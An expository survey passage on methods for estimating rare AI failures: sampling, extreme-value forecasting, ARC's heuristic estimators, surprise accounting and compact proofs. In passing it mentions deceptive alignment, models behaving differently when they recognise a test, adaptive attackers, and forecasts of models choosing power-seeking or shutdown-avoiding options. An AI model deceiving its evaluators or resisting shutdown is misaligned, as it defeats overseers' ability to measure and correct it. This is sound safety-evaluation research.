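That gain is far smaller than in the invented example, because real harmful answers vary and no steered model produces them in the right proportions. The method also requires access to the model's weights, although nobody has to understand them. An estimate that is accurate for one wording may be inaccurate for another. In one case, a harmless-looking paraphrase raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

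*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the idea to inputs. Its method gradually learns which versions of templated school mathematics problems a model tends to get wrong, and concentrates its samples on them. For models that fail on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 problems, the paper reports standard errors of about 1% of the failure rate. Failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among some models that all scored above 99.9%.

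A related technique estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often random prompts make a model produce extremely long replies. They keep the prompts that got the longest replies, generate variations that do at least as well, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, and a fifth of the final group passes the target length, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The method requires only sending prompts and reading replies, so it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some cases with as few as 200 queries. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built with a second language model, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation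 in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also work in stages, but on partly written answers. They sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift sampling effort to the partial answers that seem most likely to end in failure.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a small test

All of these methods have to produce the failures they measure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead forecast failures from a test in which none may have occurred. They replace the yes-or-no result for each query with its elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Of two queries that have never produced a harmful answer, one may have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in 100 million. They study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

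They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score is linear in that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p for the worst query by the same factor. The following invented numbers use a factor of two.

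| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 (tested) | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻² |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹ |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 queries would probably include one that produces a harmful answer about one in every ten times it is run.

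The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives the straight line. Jones and colleagues expect this type by analogy with language models' loss on data kept out of training, which falls in a regular way as developers train the models with more computing power or text. Because this is only an analogy, the assumption has to be justified by accurate forecasts.

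Their main experiment used requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 queries per topic written by a language model. The researchers tested two Claude models and the base models they came from. For each query, they measured the probability that the model would respond with a fixed harmful sentence for that topic, because this takes only a single pass through the model. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. For forecasts made from 1,000 queries, the average error was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

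The method was usually more accurate than its average errors suggest. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so large relative errors were small in absolute terms. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

The method did better in some other experiments:

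- Forecasts of how often a query would have an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold were wrong by about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method.
- In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.
- For multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, they varied the instructions that set up the model for a particular job. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were wrong by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method.

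In these experiments, the simulated deployment was at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to billions of queries, but checking this would cost too much. They always drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, so they did not measure what happens when users change.

### Tests of the forecast in 2026

Angell and colleagues remove one weakness by estimating the probability of any harmful answer instead of using the fixed harmful sentence. They split 7,725 paraphrased requests into 30% for testing and 70% for simulated deployment. Estimates from the test group predicted reasonably well how likely the deployment group was to contain a query above a given level of risk.

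Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, gave the method a harder test. They used real prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

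Their analysis divides the error into parts. Chance variation among the top scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. The most dangerous error arises when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. If one input in 300 is a specially constructed attack, a test of 44 inputs will usually contain none, while a deployment of 900 will probably contain several. The ten highest test scores then all come from ordinary inputs, and a line fitted to them can badly underestimate the worst case. Jones and colleagues may have had better results because all their queries on a topic came from a single set of instructions, while toxic prompts from real users are more varied.

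No method can forecast a model's behaviour on rare inputs if its behaviour on common ones carries little information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model so that a line fitted to a small test predicts its worst scores in a larger one. In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. The training needs safeguards, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. Without them, the forecasts improved but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The researchers trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the training needs a deployment-sized set of inputs.

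### Whether unseen inputs resemble seen ones

Every method here assumes that the tested inputs represent the ones that matter. Ordinary sampling only requires both to come from the same distribution D. Extrapolation also requires the worst inputs in deployment to continue the pattern of the worst inputs in the test. Kaur separates this from the problem of sample size, since more runs reduce the sampling error but do not make the tested inputs more representative.

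Defenders of sampling reply that the difference between past and future inputs can be measured. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from its own users with its replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's users. With a perfect simulation of the software environment, the change in conversations would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. Even with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, forecasts for the GPT-5 series were off by an average factor of only 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

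Jones and colleagues add that a developer can keep measuring elicitation probabilities on live queries after release and update the forecast as use changes. They also point out that the results of the obvious alternative, searching directly for prompts that cause failures, have to generalise too. A search can find failures that would never occur in practice and miss others because it covered the wrong prompts.

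These replies are convincing for gradual changes in ordinary use. OpenAI's evidence covers successive versions of one chatbot and leaves out business customers, software developers' traffic and conversations with attached files. Jones and colleagues accept that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and a model that recognises a test could behave differently during it. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show robustness to a sudden expansion in models' abilities. Importance sampling could find rarer failures in old conversations, but if a new ability brings a kind of failure that no old conversation can trigger, reweighting those conversations will not reveal it.

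## Heuristic arguments: estimates deduced from the weights

Sampling takes the most runs when failures are rare, and knowing how a model is built can greatly reduce the number needed. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an idealised case. Suppose the internals of the failure detector C show that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one output in a million, and nothing in the model or the input distribution connects them. The failure rate is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one failure. Measuring the conditions separately would take about three million runs, a million for each, but the estimate would be rough because each condition would appear only about once. Measuring every rate to within 10% would take about 300 million runs, still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

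ARC generalises from such cases. It treats an explanation of a model as whatever lets an algorithm deduce the model's average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling would with the same computation. On this view, a person need not be able to understand the explanation.

The estimate in this example depends heavily on the claim that nothing connects the three conditions. If one in a thousand of the outputs that meet the first condition also meets the other two, the failure rate is about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, and three million runs would probably not include a failure. The reliability of this kind of estimate therefore depends on how thoroughly people have searched for connections between the conditions.

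### The presumption of independence

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose that someone who knows the averages of two quantities X and Y, but not how they are related, should by default estimate the average of their product as E[X] × E[Y]. This is exact if X and Y are independent. The estimate should be revised only when an argument shows that X and Y are dependent.

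Consider an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. If each input is 1 half the time, the default estimate is that the gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time. Now suppose that someone traces the wiring and finds that both inputs copy the same earlier signal. The inputs are always equal, so the estimate rises to 1/2. In general,

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how far X and Y rise and fall together. The default sets it to zero, but for two equal fair inputs it is 1/4. Neither estimate requires anyone to run the circuit.

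Number theorists reason the same way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime, so the default estimate is that x and x + 2 are both prime for about one x in 191. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. This and similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on raise the estimate to about one in 145. The default estimate for x and x + 1 is also one in 191, but the true rate is zero because one of the two is always even. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probabilities in such an argument cover chance variation but not the possibility that someone has overlooked a dependence. Proofs are much harder to find because they must rule out that possibility.

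Another of their examples bears on rare failures, because it shows that a deduced estimate can be accurate about the average but far too low for a rare, coordinated event. Fifteen balls start at random positions in the left half of a frictionless pool table and move in random directions. Treating the balls as independent reduces the problem to following the distribution of a single ball, and the calculation would take no longer for 10²⁰ gas molecules. It predicts that the bias towards the left half fades exponentially, so that after 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be in either half. This is a good estimate of typical behaviour, but it leaves out the tiny chance that all the balls start out moving almost exactly parallel to the line between the two halves, in which case they can stay on the left without ever colliding. That chance shrinks only as 1/t¹⁵, where t is the time,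 so in the long run it accounts for most of the remaining bias.

Christiano and colleagues call an algorithm that reasons in this way a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about its structure, and returns a best guess even if the set is empty. They list properties a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of X + Y should equal the sum of its estimates of X and Y, repeating an argument should not change the estimate, and a proof that a quantity is at least zero should rule out a negative estimate. They knew of no estimator with all the properties on their list.

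Even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with nothing else known, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the original estimate was closer. Someone who wants to mislead can exploit this by presenting only the arguments that move the estimate in one direction.

In an interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu described a possible defence, which is that the estimator should take account of everything the arguer looked at, including values the arguer left out. An arguer who must disclose every value they check cannot know in advance which way the next one will move the estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a related requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that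 further arguments would raise its estimate, it should have raised the estimate already. The paper leaves open how to state this requirement formally.

### Passing statistics through the layers

A neural network performs many simple steps in sequence, so an estimator can apply the default at each step and pass the results to the next. The methods differ in which statistics they pass forward.

Mean propagation carries only the average of each activation, so it fails even on simple computations. A standard normal input z has an average of 0, so mean propagation estimates the average of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1. It also fails when different parts of a computation share an input. For the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) with fair binary inputs, it multiplies 1/4 by 1/4 and estimates the probability that the circuit outputs 1 as 1/16. ARC notes that the true value is 1/8,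 because the circuit outputs 1 whenever its three inputs are all 1.

Covariance propagation also carries the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. Wu sets out the steps for an MLP. The estimator treats the activations at each layer as jointly Gaussian, a many-dimensional bell curve that means and covariances describe completely. Multiplying by a table of weights A turns a list of means μ into Aμ and a table of covariances Σ into AΣAᵀ, with no approximation. For a ReLU applied to a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output is

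E[ReLU(x)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. The output of a ReLU is not Gaussian, since every negative value has become zero. The estimator nevertheless replaces it with the Gaussian that has the same means and covariances, and moves on to the next layer. Wu calls methods of this type deduction-projection estimators, because they alternate between an exact deduction and a simplification.

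Cumulant propagation carries further statistics. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance. The third measures what three quantities do together beyond what their means and pairwise covariances account for:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

Suppose that X and Y are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and that Z is their product. No two of the three are correlated, so covariance propagation treats them as unrelated and estimates the average of XYZ as 0. But XYZ is always 1, and the third joint cumulant of X, Y and Z, which is also 1, measures the dependence that the covariances do not. Higher cumulants measure such dependence among four or more quantities. Cumulant propagation extends the presumption of independence by setting every cumulant it does not track to zero.

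Tracking every covariance and higher-order cumulant soon takes too much computation, because a thousand activations have about half a million pairs and more than 160 million triples. An argument can help simply by listing the ones worth tracking. ARC calls this kind of help "advice".

Cumulant propagation can also produce impossible estimates. Suppose that X has mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant 2, and that the estimator sets the fourth cumulant to zero. Its estimate of the average of (X² − 2X − 1)² is then −2, although a square is never negative. Because of this failure, Christiano and colleagues do not regard the method as the right general answer. Requiring the estimates always to fit some real probability distribution would prevent the problem, but Xu told Filan that this is very likely impossible in practice, because working out which combinations of values are logically possible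 takes too much computation.

### A network small enough to check

An invented network with two inputs shows where the errors come from. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, and

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1).

Covariance propagation estimates the average output in four steps.

1. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 2. Their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent.
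2. The ReLU formula gives h₁ and h₂ a mean of 1/√π, or 0.564. Each has a variance of 1 − 1/π, or 0.682.
3. The last value before the final ReLU, z = h₁ + h₂ − 1, therefore has a mean of 0.128 and a variance of 1.363, which is a standard deviation of 1.168.
4. Treating z as Gaussian and applying the ReLU formula again gives 0.128 × 0.544 + 1.168 × 0.397, or about 0.533.

Exact integration gives 0.526. The output has a standard deviation of about 0.87, so random sampling would need about 18,600 runs to reduce its standard error to the size of this error.

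The mean and variance in step 3 are exact, so the whole error comes from step 4, which ignores every cumulant of z beyond the second. The real distribution of z is lopsided, with a third cumulant of about 1.85, while a Gaussian's is always 0. Both hidden units output zero together a quarter of the time, which gives z its minimum value of −1, but the Gaussian puts about 17% of its probability below −1. The Edgeworth series, a standard formula for adjusting a Gaussian to fit further cumulants, removes most of the error.

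| Statistics used | Estimate (true value 0.5265) | Error | Sampling runs for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means only | 0 | 0.5265 | 3 |
| Means and covariances | 0.5328 | 0.0064 | 18,600 |
| The same, plus the third cumulant of z | 0.5230 | 0.0035 | 62,000 |
| The same, plus the fourth cumulant of z | 0.5254 | 0.0011 | 640,000 |

This network is an easy case for the method because its hidden units are independent and their statistics are exact. In a deeper network, an error at one layer becomes part of the input to the next.

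### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC calls such estimates mechanistic, though the term has no formal definition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of its researchers, gives ARC's usual working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Under this rule, a hundred inputs that all produce 1 in ARC's earlier example justify an estimate of only 100/2ⁿ.

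The rule also applies inside the model. If two neurons fire together on 100 sample inputs, the estimator must not treat them as correlated in general. It also must not deduce a description of an early layer's activations, draw 100 samples from that description and generalise from them. ARC is this strict because it worries about deceptive alignment, and the parts of a deceptive model could look as harmless on sample inputs as the whole model does.

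The overview illustrates the rule with the Liouville function λ(i), which is +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three and λ(12) is −1. Suppose we want to estimate the average of λ over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, about a billion, and we compute λ for 1,000 of them and get a total of −40. A sampling estimate divides by 1,000 and returns −0.04. A mechanistic estimator can start from the assumptions that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. Under these assumptions, the 1,000 values give no information about the others, so the estimator takes the others to sum to zero, divides −40 by 2³⁰ and returns about −0.00000004. It may even choose the 1,000 numbers at random, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative.

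If the assumptions are roughly right, the mechanistic estimate is much more accurate. The sum of 2³⁰ independent random signs typically has a magnitude of about √(2³⁰), or 32,768, so their average has a magnitude of about 0.00003. The mechanistic estimate would be off by about that much, while the sampling estimate would typically be off by about 0.03.

Mathematicians have long known that the average of λ tends to zero. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, implies the stronger result that the sum of λ up to N grows no faster than N raised to any power above 1/2. This is very close to the square-root growth that independence predicts.

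The hypothesis does not imply independence, although a footnote in ARC's overview says it does. The values of λ are not strictly independent, since doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) always equals −λ(i). The bound also leaves open whether neighbouring values, such as λ(i) and λ(i + 1), are correlated. An estimator that assumes independence can still do well if the dependences barely affect the quantity it estimates. ARC does not claim that its assumptions always hold, but it believes that whenever one fails badly, some further argument would explain the failure and could serve as advice. It calls this the no-coincidence principle.

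Without a definition, borderline cases are matters of judgement. There is no simple formula for the covariance of two ReLUs' outputs, which requires a two-dimensional calculation. Wu accepts numerical methods for this, even randomised ones, because a two-dimensional space is small enough to explore thoroughly. ARC also allows estimators to learn about the input distribution from samples, since no analysis of a model's weights could show how often people ask it for help with homework. ARC justifies this by arguing that training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas the process that generates the data has not been optimised this way unless someone has tampered with it.

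A mechanistic estimate can also use samples to learn about the inputs. If the inputs come from a bell curve with a known width but an unknown centre, the estimator can locate the centre from the samples and then deduce the model's average output over the whole curve. The error still shrinks with the number of samples at the usual rate, but ARC expects it to be smaller than the error from running the model on the same samples.

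### Surprise accounting

An argument can lead to the right answer without explaining much. Checking every input proves that a circuit always outputs TRUE, but leaves a separate coincidence for each input. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a score for explanations:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

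ARC measures both parts in bits, and a lower total means a better explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit and ten heads in a row have 10. The surprise of an explanation is the number of bits of apparent coincidence it points out, such as two components matching when they could equally well have differed.

The post's example is a circuit with eight TRUE-or-FALSE inputs. Its top and bottom halves each combine all eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some connections, and a final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as the result of a coin flip.

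| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which makes 256 TRUEs much less surprising. The pattern of NOT gates covers 15 pairs of matching connections, so describing it takes 15 more bits. This pattern implies that the two halves tend to disagree slightly, which raises the expected rate of TRUE to 78.1% and barely improves the total. The last observation is that the bottom half is exactly the negation of the top half, because "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". Stating this takes another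 7 bits, one for each pair of gates, and completes the explanation, since one half or the other must always be TRUE.

ARC knows that a better explanation is unlikely, because the circuit was made by choosing the top half at random and then copying and negating it. More generally, the post suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By the same standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised a list of facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

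The score depends on a choice of background assumptions. Noticing that the final gate is an OR counts as one bit only if the gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. With sixteen equally likely kinds of gate, it would count as four. There is no agreed way to choose these assumptions for a real neural network. ARC nevertheless hopes to find explanations automatically. It would set up a general form of explanation with adjustable numbers, then use gradient descent, the method used to train networks, to minimise the total surprise.

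### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture about what explanations should make possible. In simplified form, the conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting θ of its weights has some advice π, such that G and π together meet four conditions for every tolerance ε.

- **Runtime:** G takes no more time than a constant multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network.
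- **Error:** G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. This equals the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples.
- **Length of advice:** π is no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ.
- **Method:** G is mechanistic.

For the small network above, a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs and allows an error of 0.0087. Covariance propagation has an error of 0.0064, which is within this limit. A tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to a million runs and allows an error of 0.00087, but even the version with four cumulants has a larger error than that. An estimator that satisfies the principle must keep improving as it gets more time.

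ARC limits the size of the advice partly because it wants to learn the advice alongside the weights. It also considers the limit reasonable in principle, because it thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence if an object contained much more structure than a description as large as the object itself could record.

This simplified form has a loophole, because the advice could simply state the network's average output and G could copy it. ARC therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. For a chatbot, c might be the developer's instructions and x the user's message. The advice stays fixed while c varies at random, and G must estimate the average output over x for each context. The condition on the error becomes

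E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where M_θ is the network with weights θ. If c consists of 100 random bits, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, and advice of the permitted length cannot list an answer for each. It has to record something about how the network works.

The condition applies to the average over contexts because no estimator could be expected to succeed on every context. For example, the network might run c as a computer program on x. Some value of c would then be an extremely obscure program. The advice cannot depend on c, so it would not help with that program.

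ARC asks only for a match with sampling because some networks contain little structure to exploit. For example, a network might receive 100 bits but respond only to the first ten, and output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, with no pattern to which ones. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%. If G receives advice that only those ten bits matter, it can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. But if G has time for only 512 runs, it has to count each unchecked combination as one half. Its typical error is then about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for sampling, which is a modest improvement.

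ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure. This hope does not follow from the principle, since an estimator could satisfy all the conditions without ever beating sampling by much.

Under the main version of the principle, good advice exists, but the principle gives no way to find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm produces the weights from a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. An explaining algorithm receives the same seed and must produce the advice in at most a constant multiple of the training time. G's error must then match that of sampling, averaged over seeds as well as contexts. In practice the explaining algorithm would follow training as it happened and record each piece of structure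 as it formed. If this took as long as training itself, the total time would double, which ARC would consider acceptable to avoid a catastrophe.

Neither version requires G to check the advice. Suppose that training consists of trying many random networks and keeping the one with the most extreme average output. An algorithm with access to the search could report that the chosen network is an outlier but could not briefly demonstrate this, so G would have to rely on the report without checking it. ARC accepts this in the train-and-explain version because the guarantee of accuracy covers the whole procedure, including the algorithm that produces the advice.

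ARC has tested the role of advice less than any other part of its approach. The estimators it had developed by the end of 2025 were for problems with random parameters, such as MLPs with random weights, where training has added no structure and the estimator needs no advice.

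## Proofs as a measure of understanding

A valid formal proof rules out the errors that an overlooked dependence can cause in a heuristic estimate. Some researchers therefore judge whether someone understands a model by whether they can give a short proof of a good bound on its performance. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents these "compact proofs" as a way to grade any causal explanation of a network for accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced it.

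### Why length and tightness go together

The invented two-input network from the covariance propagation example can also illustrate this idea. It computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and outputs ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). Suppose someone wants to prove an upper bound on the output when both inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

A crude proof bounds each hidden unit separately. Each can reach 1, so the output cannot exceed 1. This limit is too high, because h₁ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0.5, while h₂ reaches 1 only when x₂ is −0.5. Repeating the argument for separate slices of the range of x₂ lowers the limit to the width of a slice, but makes the proof longer. Someone who looks at the structure can find a tighter limit. Each hidden unit is either on or off, so h₁ + h₂ must equal 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 2x₁. None of these can exceed 1, so the output is always 0.

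| Proof | Cases to check | Proven limit on the output (true maximum 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Bound each hidden unit separately | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with x₂ cut into 2 slices | 2 | 0.5 |
| The same, with x₂ cut into 100 slices | 100 | 0.01 |
| Consider which hidden units are on | 4 | 0 |

Neither the length of a proof nor the tightness of its bound would measure understanding alone. Running a model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy without any insight, but the proof is very long. The claim that a model is at least 0% accurate needs no proof. On this view, an explanation is valuable if it gives a tighter bound with a proof of the same length, or the same bound with a shorter proof. Anyone can check the length and the bound, so the result doesn't depend on whether a reader finds the explanation convincing. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) pursues the same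 aim with a different measure, the length of the shortest description of the model that an explanation allows.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) puts this idea into practice. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 (the Max-of-K task with K = 4). Each model has one attention layer with a single head and no MLP. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could run the models on all of them. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

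The models attend more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copy the numbers they attend to into the output. The researchers turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies. Each strategy consists of a computation on the weights and a theorem that the result never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The theorem is short and holds for any model of this design, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation.

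One strategy, the "cubic" proof, works as follows.

1. Split the model's output into the effects of three parts: one sets how much attention each number gets, one copies the numbers, and one runs directly from the last number to the output.
2. Replace each input with simpler ones that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, (12, 50, 31, 20) leads to (12, 50, 12, 20) and (31, 50, 31, 20), among others. Attention averages what it copies, so a mixture of 12 and 31 can do no more harm than two copies of whichever is worse. If the model is right on all the simpler inputs, it must be right on the original.
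3. Assume the worst order. If any arrangement of the same numbers could cause a mistake, count them all as mistakes. This loses little, because position hardly affects these models.
4. Check every combination of largest, last and third number. There are about 87,000, with a few cases for each. The proven bound is the share of the original inputs that pass.

Gross and colleagues ablate the unexplained parts of a model by setting them to the values that would hurt performance most, because a proof has to hold in every case.

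| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every third number separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate the direct part, with a crude limit on the remainder | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The correction for shared inputs addresses a problem that also arises in the two-input network. When two terms depend on the same number, bounding them separately lets that number take a different value in each. Moving most of the shared dependence into one term doubles the proven accuracy with almost no extra computation.

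The cubic proof also works for longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, it gave an average bound of 88.4% in under two minutes. Running the model on every input would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

These bounds are looser than those testing can provide. A proven accuracy of 95.3% allows a failure rate of up to 4.7%. A tester who ran about 63 random inputs without a failure could claim the same limit with 95% confidence, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The proof removes the remaining 5% of doubt, but only for the input distribution it covers, in which every list is equally likely.

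The results support the link between understanding and proof. Among proofs of about the same length, bounds were tighter for models whose attention followed the simple size rule more closely. For the strategy with the clearest trend, how closely a model followed the rule accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. However, across all the strategies, those that used more of the explanation gave weaker bounds, because they also simplified the model more.

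### Gaps in accepted explanations

Attempts at proof have exposed gaps in explanations that seemed complete. Nanda and colleagues explained how a network does modular addition by saying that it combines two angles, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this does not explain how the MLP combines them. A later account described the MLP by listing its output for every input, which is no shorter than running the network. The 2024 paper instead explains the MLP as performing numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of strips.

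*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers a wider class of tasks, of which addition modulo p is a simple case. A group is a set with a suitable rule for combining any two of its members, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. Earlier papers claimed to understand how networks learn such rules, but this one found a good deal of structure they had missed. Compact proofs supported its new explanation for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the researchers could not prove a bound did not fit the explanation.

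That is good evidence that a failed proof can reveal a wrong explanation. But a proof can also fail because nobody has found an efficient way to turn a correct explanation into one, so a loose bound is harder to interpret than a tight one.

### How small errors accumulate

Gross and colleagues identify accumulating error as a key obstacle to compact proofs. In their models, attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. The product is very simple because its main pattern, which depends on the size of each number, is about 620 times as strong as the next. But when the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed the worst about how the leftover errors combined, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting bound on accuracy useless.

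This problem gets worse in deeper networks. Suppose an explanation is wrong by at most 0.01 at each of ten layers, and each layer can at most triple the error it receives. The proof must then allow for a final error of about 295, even if the layers actually leave errors the same size and the total is at most 0.1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small in a real network.

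*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) encountered this problem in a language model with 33 million parameters. To avoid writing a new proof by hand for every model and task, the researchers devised a general procedure for building proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to rebuild the activations of several layers. Bounds within a single MLP layer were informative, but the errors grew from layer to layer, and the bound for the whole model was useless. Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% and barely reduced the accuracy of its reconstructions.

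### What verification tools can handle

Automatic tools can already prove some facts about networks without a human explanation. Many of them pass bounds through the layers, as in the crude proof above, and split the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner of the main track settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A tool that its developers built with Claude Code in two months came second.

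The networks in the competition had between about a hundred and 138 million parameters, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest, an image classifier, appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformer benchmark used networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. In most problems, the tools had to determine whether a network's answer could change within a small region around a given input. One exception required proofs about control systems over their entire range of states, but these networks had at most six inputs and about 4,000 parameters. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.

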